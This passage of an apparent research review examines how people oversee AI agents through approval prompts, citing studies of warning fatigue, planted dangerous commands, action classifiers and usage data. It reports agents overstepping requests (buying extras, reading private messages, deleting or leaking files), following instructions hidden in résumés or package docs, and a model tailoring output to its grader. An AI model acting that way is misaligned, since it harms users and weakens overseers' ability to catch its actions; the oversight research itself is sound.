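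Warning design may explain part of the gap between 33.0% and 70.2%, but Akhawe and Felt found several other possible causes. Chrome didn't let users click through identity warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal. If Chrome users would always have heeded those warnings, this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked every time. If someone left one suspicious site and visited another nine times, Firefox would record one click-through from two warnings (50%), and Chrome would record nine from ten (90%). The Firefox figure for identity warnings also comes from a much smaller sample of people using a pre-release version.

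Extra clicks probably weren't the reason. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet people dismissed Chrome's more often.

Google later found stronger evidence that design matters when it tested a new identity warning in Chrome that used visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. The share who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points. An approval prompt can't easily do the same, because the program displaying it usually can't determine whether the command is dangerous, whereas a browser warning has a recommended answer, which is to leave. The program could highlight "no" when an automated check flags a command as suspicious, but much would then depend on the quality of that check.

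Two other findings from Akhawe and Felt are less reassuring for the oversight of coding agents. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, and users of experimental browser versions often had higher click-through rates too. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill may make people more willing to take risks, though the pattern didn't hold for every warning. Chrome's most common type of identity warning also had the highest click-through rate, 81.8%, compared with 57.4% for warnings about expired certificates. Habituation could explain this, but people may also have been right to find the common type less alarming.

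### When dismissing an alert is right

Clicking through a warning can be a good decision. Warnings about a site's identity often appear because a harmless site is misconfigured, and a user who recognises the site may be right to continue. Nearly all of the malware and phishing warnings in Akhawe and Felt's study were correct, however, so the ideal click-through rate for those was close to zero. The browsers' records didn't show whether a user's decision was informed or careless.

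Hospital prescribing software alerts doctors to possible drug interactions, allergies and excessive doses, and doctors can override the alerts. The override rate alone doesn't show whether a doctor has stopped reading alerts or knows, for example, that the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. To find out, somebody has to review the patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate.

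The same applies to approval rates for agents. If 99 out of 100 proposed commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 of them, and someone who never read the prompts would approve all 100, including the harmful one. A product that remembers "always allow" answers also changes the rate, because it removes many of the prompts that a user would have approved, as Firefox's stored exceptions did.

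### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it. They argue that overseeing agents erodes the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires. It is a position paper with no new data, so the strength of its argument depends on the studies it cites.

In one of the more relevant studies, experienced software developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study documents these shortcuts, but it doesn't show that supervising agents made the developers worse at their work. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance, and on a study that found weaker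 brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The people in both studies had help with a task and weren't approving an agent's actions. The colonoscopy study is also observational, so it can't rule out other causes.

The claim that oversight itself erodes skill is therefore an inference. It is reasonable for developers who stop writing code, since they lose practice whether or not they also answer prompts, but weaker for someone who approves a few commands a day and does the rest of the work by hand.

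Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its explanation reads smoothly, and the agent's developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified, easily skimmed plans, which reviewers scrutinise even less. The paper supports this with evidence that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, but it doesn't demonstrate the loop in an agent. The loop would also occur only if companies measured quality by approvals without checking whether the approved actions were good. Højmark and colleagues' result makes the loop somewhat more plausible, since o3 increasingly followed what it believed its grader wanted, and in this loop the grader would be a tired user.

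Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Their reply shows that authorising actions is harder than evaluating search results, but not that people can't learn to do it better.

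One of their proposed remedies is to plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Baggage screening already uses a version of this, and it resembles the one remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Slightly less trust in agents might be an improvement, but there is also a risk that someone accidentally runs a planted command.

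They also propose that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its work. This would remove the temptation to approve an action without checking it just to get the job done, and would give the decision to someone who didn't write the request.

### How far this carries over to agents

The main difference between agents' users and the people in these studies is that users set the task themselves. Someone who wrote a clear request has a purpose that a wrong instruction could contradict, which Skitka's students did not. Users could also lose their own files, which may motivate them to check, and the paper on intrinsic motivation found that motivation can reduce the low-prevalence effect.

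But the prompt also blocks the user's work, which gives them a reason to approve. Browser warnings also block what the user is doing, and people still turned back from more than three-quarters of the malware warnings. However, someone who turns back from a web page usually loses little, since another page may have the same information, while refusing an agent's command can stall a job that has been running for an hour.

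Browser warnings and agent approval prompts differ even more in frequency. Akhawe and Felt recorded about 6.0 million malware warnings in 2.1 million copies of Chrome over roughly five weeks, or fewer than three for each copy that showed any. A coding agent that asks about every command can exceed that in a few minutes. The study is good evidence that people heed an occasional, well-designed warning, but it gives little reason to expect the same care at the fortieth prompt of the morning. Research on habituation is a better guide to how people respond to prompts that frequent.

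Hardly any of this research bears on whether approval comes too late. In Skitka's experiment, the gauges showed the correct reading when the aid gave its wrong instruction, and a browser warning appears before the dangerous page loads, so an attentive person could have avoided the error in either case. The studies measured attention and didn't compare early checks with late ones.

Bainbridge, who comes closest to addressing the question of timing, notes that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, because they couldn't make good decisions without it. A user who returns from a meeting to an approval prompt at the agent's fortieth step has had no such preparation. Time to read back through the earlier steps would help that user, even if the prompt still appeared at the same point.

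## Controlled experiments on people supervising AI agents

Research on cockpits and browsers suggests that people check poorly when prompts are frequent and dangers are rare. Since 2025, several groups have run experiments on people supervising AI agents. The share of bad actions that people stopped varies greatly from one experiment to another.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic reported the largest experiment in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would start in auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers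 to approval prompts.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

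Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue of the kind Turan modelled would produce such a decline, but the decline explains little of the overall approval rate. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate, they would have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands instead of 86%.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the command would appear. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, part of the decline would come from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

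Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have matched their score. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. These ratios are rough, because the testers may have behaved differently from ordinary users. The classifier's 89% is also reported without the rate at which it blocked harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

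The testers weren't working on their own projects and had none of their own files to lose, which may have made them less careful, as in some laboratory studies of browser warnings. Anthropic hasn't published the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was to these testers. The announcement calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart. The company was also testing its own product, and the result supported a decision it was announcing. A better experiment could well produce a figure some way above 13.6%, but these problems would have to be very large to account for the whole gap between that and 89%.

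The software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison worries more about prompt injection and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on it. In one attack he describes, the instructions for an outside software package tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the command that fetches them is malicious. A developer who read that command carefully might still see only a routine step. Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so it provides little evidence about how people would handle this one.

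### An assistant that oversteps

People did much better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who didn't work in the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. Eleven actions were needed for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

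Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or refused every action. A second group answered only the ten prompts that a language model passed on to them, which included all seven overreach actions. The model had let the other eight actions run, all of which were needed. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

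| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreach stopped | Overreach approved when a prompt appeared |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Approved every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Answered prompts a model passed on | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Set rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 on average | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who reviewed each action before it ran also approved 94.1% of the needed actions, so they weren't stopping overreach by refusing everything. Nearly a third of the overreach they approved was the assistant calling the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, they stopped about 68% of the overreach.

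Many users would consider such a call helpful. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, whether or not it did harm, and someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may simply want it. In those cases the prompt has obtained the user's consent, which is one of the purposes its defenders give for it.

The group that set rules in advance did worst, mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules prompted participants to review 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

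Some of the stricter participants may have chosen "never", which would leave more lenient people to answer the prompts. That can't explain the whole difference, because this group let more overreach through even when the actions blocked by "never" rules are included. The experiment doesn't show why people approved so much of what they were still asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel the risk was already under control, but Yan didn't test this.

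Before the simulated day began, all participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In the group that set rules, participants who had answered "never" were later prompted to approve a matching overreach action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24. People were stricter in advance than at the prompt, which gives some support to the critics who want decisions made earlier.

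But people were reluctant to turn those views into binding rules. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for the private-information category, where every action was overreach and a "never" rule would have stopped all of it without blocking anything the user needed. Participants could not have known this in advance, and in the other categories "never" rules could also block needed actions, as they did 11 times across the group.

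Yan first assigned participants to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the group that set rules. These recruits could have distorted the comparison if they were unusually lenient, so Yan repeated the analysis with the 94 usable participants from the initial sample. In that sample, the group that set rules stopped 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. The gap was 20 points in the full sample, so the later recruits didn't create it. But only 16 of the initial participants set rules, and the estimate ranges from 10 to 40 points. The difference between the group that set rules and the model-screened group was no longer statistically reliable in the initial sample after correction for multiple comparisons.

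### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both be right

Yan's participants stopped more than four times the share of bad actions that Anthropic's testers did. The experiments differed in too many ways for the results to contradict each other.

| Difference | Anthropic's testers | Yan's per-action group | Is there evidence that it matters? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Wording of the prompt | A command | A plain description, such as "Read your private messages" | Untested on the same actions |
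| Length of the session | More than 50 prompts for some | 18 prompts | Some, but it can explain only a small part |
| Share of bad actions | One planted command per session | 7 of 18 | Untested at low rates in work with agents |
| What counted as bad | A dangerous command | A step outside the request | Untested |
| The person's main job | Coding | Judging the assistant's actions | Untested |
| Preparation | None reported | Eight questions about what an assistant may do | Untested |

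The wording of an approval prompt probably matters a good deal. Most people know whether they want an assistant to read their private messages, but they have to understand a shell command before they can object to it. Technical detail can also help. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer harmful actions when the prompt added exact inputs to a short description. Nobody has yet compared how one group responds to a raw command with how another responds to a plain description of it.

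Session length is the only explanation in the table with direct evidence, but it leaves most of the gap with Yan's 59.6% unexplained. Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Studies of visual search give reason to expect that people will miss a larger share of bad actions when those actions are rare. Yan's two groups allow a partial test, because overreach accounted for 7 of 10 prompts (70%) in the second group and 7 of 18 (39%) in the first. The second group stopped slightly less overreach, even though people in it spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds on average instead of 8. However, they had been told that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, which may have affected their answers. Both percentages are also far above one bad prompt in a hundred, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when bad actions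 are that rare.

Reviewers need different knowledge to spot overreach than to spot danger. Yan's participants had to compare an action with the request to spot overreach, while a tester had to know what a command would do to the computer to tell whether it was dangerous. A dangerous command can also appear to serve the task, whereas a public post about someone's travels plainly has nothing to do with booking an airport ride.

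The last two differences may matter as much as the others. Yan told participants their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". They had just answered questions about an assistant that buys optional extras or reads private messages without being asked. Anthropic's testers had coding to do, and nothing in the published account suggests anyone had prepared them to look for danger.

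*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also found very little detection, this time among people who had their own work to finish. In the experiment, 303 people worked on realistic jobs with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one of the nine scenarios, a note hidden in a résumé led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and only 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had said they were confident of perceiving risks from AI. Participants weren't approving individual actions, so these rates can't be compared directly with 13.6%, but they make it more plausible that people notice less when supervision is not their main job. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent. The effective ones interrupted the work and made checking easy.

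### Reviewing finished code

If approving each command catches too little, a developer could let the agent finish and then inspect the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a defect in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

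Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the supplied checks, but often not something that would expose the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 tasks, recognised the defect in 30 of those, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

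So at least part of the failure came from not knowing what to test. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that technical experts were often easier to deceive. The two findings are compatible, since knowing how to test a function is different from suspecting the agent that wrote it.

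After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They made additional checks about as often as before but recognised defects more often, and their confidence hardly changed. Practice could also have contributed to the improvement, because there was no comparison group that continued without feedback.

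A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after one where the code had failed its checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the result as suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. If the effect is real, a developer who catches an agent making an obvious mistake may read the next approval prompt closely and then relax after one routine command.

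The participants could read all the code, run their own examples and take as long as they needed. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. Few people would spend that long on one approval prompt. Reviewing finished work allows more time and shows the whole result, but it helps only where mistakes can still be undone.

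### Reading the agent's record

Many products let users review an agent's steps. This record should help someone who sees an approval prompt partway through a job, but it can be long and tedious to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

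In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, approve consequential actions and take control of the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. This is a problem for proposals to replace action approval with plan approval, because a plan to look up the prices and compare them would have been sensible, and the error appeared only when the agent carried it out.

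The second study compared summaries of the agent's completed work. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries covered different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

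In the third study, the researchers added an improved list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's record and linked each item to the evidence. Each participant judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | Record with linked requirements |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| All judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
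| Wrong answers accepted (implied by the published figures) | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display therefore didn't help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record. People may have found errors faster with the new display, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is a little better supported, and worrying because it occurred when people were wrong.

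By contrast, people who saw Hossain and colleagues' fuller prompts approved fewer harmful actions, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The source of the information may explain the difference. Hossain and colleagues took theirs from a separate record of what the agent had done, and their prompt gave no verdict. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's own account listed it as met, even if that was false. They suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence, but they didn't test the display without them.

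### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A person can also watch an agent continuously and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this on 16 imitation websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data or a false claim that stock was running out. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection.

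Participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone on 10 of the 16 websites, equally often on four and less often on two. Tang and colleagues include the four ties when they describe supervision as better on 14. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

Much of the advantage may have come from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator by itself earlier, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are the most like approval prompts, because the agent would normally leave the decision to a person.

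| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Unnecessary account registration | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

Supervision seemed to help with four of these and hurt with one, although the last two differences amount to only a person or two. Participants often abandoned a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, so they could avoid a manipulation without recognising it. This supports the defenders' view that a veto can prevent harm even if the person using it doesn't understand exactly what is wrong. But the experiment didn't measure what was lost when participants abandoned useful work.

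Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Some looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed misleading claims about the others. Participants reported not noticing a manipulative design in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent made a choice, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Guessing took time away from inspecting the website. A short explanation from the agent might have helped, although such explanations can be wrong.

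### Harm spread over several prompts

None of these experiments tested whether a person can detect a harmful goal across a series of prompts that each look harmless. Anthropic's planted command was dangerous by itself. Yan's seven overreach actions had no common purpose, so remembering the earlier ones would have helped little in judging the next. The participants who reviewed code and answers were looking for mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the manipulation came from the websites, not from the agent's own goal.

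Hossain and colleagues came closest, because some of the harmful actions in their study could be recognised only from earlier steps. With the fullest prompt, people approved 22 of 80 such actions, compared with 7 of 40 whose harm was visible in the action itself. With the plain log, they approved 29 of 80 and 10 of 40, respectively. Harm that depended on earlier steps seemed somewhat harder to catch with either display, although the groups were small and the scenarios differed.

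But each of those decisions belonged to a separate scenario, and participants read about the earlier steps without having approved them. A real user might have approved eleven steps before the twelfth completes the harm. Having seen those steps could help the user recognise where they were leading, but it could also make the user more willing to approve one more.

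## Usage records and reports from people who approve agent actions

Usage records cover far more decisions than experiments do, and the people making them are working on their own projects. But researchers running an experiment know which action is the bad one, while usually nobody has checked which of the approved actions in usage records were harmful. This makes approval rates, the most quoted figures in the debate, hard to interpret.

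### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. But it also conceded that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. Four very different reviewers could produce these results:

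| Reviewer | Harmless commands approved | Dangerous command | Approval rate |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Perfect | 999 of 999 | Refused | 99.9% |
| Never reads the prompt | 999 of 999 | Approved | 100% |
| Careful about danger, and fussy | 970 of 999 | Refused | 97% |
| Fussy, but misses the danger | 969 of 999 | Approved | 97% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although only one of them prevented the harm. A 97% approval rate means 30 refusals in 1,000 actions, and with danger this rare, at least 29 of those refusals must have some other cause, such as a clumsy approach or a change of mind.

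The share of approval prompts that involve dangerous actions is unknown, but automated reviewers, which don't get tired, also approve nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have required a person's approval, but an automated reviewer assessed them instead and approved 713. Such reviewers sometimes approve dangerous actions and deny safe ones, so the seven denials are not a count of dangerous actions. They do suggest that a conscientious person reviewing the same actions would rarely have denied one.

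The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have stopped reading, the agents may have improved and proposed fewer commands worth refusing, or the users who refused most often may have moved to other modes. Anthropic's figures don't separate these explanations. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and the case for inattention depends much more on that result than on the 97%.

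### Why people reject plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more. That is probably right, but users may also reject plans that aren't dangerous.

Developers' accounts of their own work suggest other reasons. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents why they intervened while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone reviewing a plan could raise any of the first three complaints about it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu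 (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe developers who routinely negotiate over plans. One would ask the agent why it needed two classes or had laid out the folders a certain way.

Much of the 39% is therefore probably ordinary editing. Users also lose little by sending a plan back, because the agent hasn't done any of the work yet. And a user who has chosen to see a plan presumably wants to read it, whereas most permission prompts appear without the user asking for them.

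The two rates are also measured per plan and per prompt, and a task may have one plan but dozens of prompts. If each prompt has a 3% chance of refusal, a task with 13 prompts produces on average as many refusals as a single plan does, and a task with 40 produces about three times as many. So although people push back on a plan more often than on a single prompt, they may not push back on plans more often over a whole task.

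Unlike approvals, rejections show that people read plans and have opinions about them, but they don't show that people would recognise a harmful goal in a well-written plan. Testing that would require planting harmful plans, as Anthropic's researchers planted commands.

### Prompts that never appear

Users have also set many actions to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent, since a Python program can delete or upload a file as easily as a shell command can. It does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only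 of those with a rule, so the share of active users with a very broad rule could be nearly half or about a quarter.

At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among the company's own staff, a "sizable minority" of whom let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another agent with its checks turned off. The security company UpGuard examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub, and reports that they grant extensive rights to download material and to read, write and delete files. UpGuard sells security services, and people who publish their settings may be more careless than most, but its finding agrees with the two AI companies' own records.

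Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines people who switched off nearly every prompt with people who got tired of approving `npm test`, so it is less alarming than it looks. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative. Better-designed prompts would have made no difference in those sessions, because users saw hardly any prompts.

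Some people who stop approving each action may supervise in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops). Anthropic interprets this pattern as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

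The shift may partly reflect differences between users rather than changes in how each user worked. The analysis covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred less manual approval from the start. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some of the shift may come from people finding the setting they had wanted all along.

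In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some stopped it because they already had what they needed, and most interruptions were not about danger. Claude classified the reasons, so the shares are approximate. People can interrupt an agent only after it has begun to act, which may be too late if the action cannot be undone.

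Only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic sampled from other companies' agents appeared irreversible. If that estimate is roughly right and the program can identify irreversible actions, a person could approve every one of them while reviewing fewer than one action in a hundred. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

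### Harm in sessions that Anthropic flagged

Anthropic also tried to compare how much harm occurs under manual approval and in auto mode, which approval and interruption rates don't measure. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, based on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

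At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which weakens the comparison. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and six cases of serious harm, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if, for example, attempts that auto mode blocked still triggered flags. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out.

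Users had also chosen their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so people who approved by hand may have been using agents with access to more production databases. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because auto mode suits long tasks, which give an agent more time to do damage. All the sessions came from account holders who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The company doesn't report any human check of the model's grades.

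The comparison establishes that serious harm nobody asked for gets past manual approval in ordinary work. It is much weaker evidence that auto mode reduces such harm. It also can't show why the approvals failed, because Anthropic doesn't report what the prompts displayed or how long users looked at them.

### Reports of damaged files

Users' complaints contain more of that detail. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Where the reports gave enough information to tell, 40% of the harm could not be repaired. The researchers then assigned causes, often several to one report.

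| Cause | Reports |
| :--- | :--- |
| The program around the model (weak filters, sandboxes or policies) | 218 |
| The model | 168 |
| – pursued the wrong goal | 76 |
| – went beyond the task's scope | 50 |
| – lost the user's instructions during a long session | 28 |
| – followed planted instructions | 21 |
| The user's review | 105 |
| – the user had allowed all actions in advance | 80 |
| – the prompt was uninformative | 31 |

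In the 80 cases of automatic approval, the users had turned the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, saying that people accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. This is plausible, but the reports don't show how many of these users would have refused the fatal command if they had seen it.

The 31 uninformative prompts showed a command without explaining its effect. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex showed a dense line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it again, and offered never to ask about that editing command again. Short commands that run a script, such as `python3 setup.py`, can be just as opaque.

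Late approval is not among the listed causes. The closest is the model pursuing the wrong goal, which accounts for 76 reports, for instance when it deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Even there, a prompt that named the files and included the word "delete" would have come in time. The 28 reports of lost instructions are evidence against relying only on an early check. In these cases the user had set a limit properly, but the program lost it when condensing a long conversation to save space, so someone who reviewed the original request would have found nothing wrong with it.

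None of these counts can be used as a failure rate for approval. People post about an agent that wiped their drive but seldom about a deletion they refused, so public reports rarely include cases where approval worked. The counts also rely partly on automated labelling, since the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and an agent then labelled all 290 under their review.

### What developers say they read

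For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could tick more than one statement.

| Statement | Share who ticked it |
| :--- | :--- |
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
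| I pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |

The first and last rows seem inconsistent, since many more people claim to pay close attention than claim to read carefully. Some may mean they save their attention for the requests that matter. When asked, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they stopped reviewing altogether three hours before a deadline.

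When most approval prompts are harmless, it makes sense for people to save their attention for the dangerous ones. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers do this only to a limited extent. Of the developers surveyed, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who said this about a particular type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services, which is how a stolen password would leave the machine.

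Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Someone can read every changed line and still miss a leaked password, because the leak leaves no trace in the code. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). Heavy users probably hear about more problems and also click through more approvals, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

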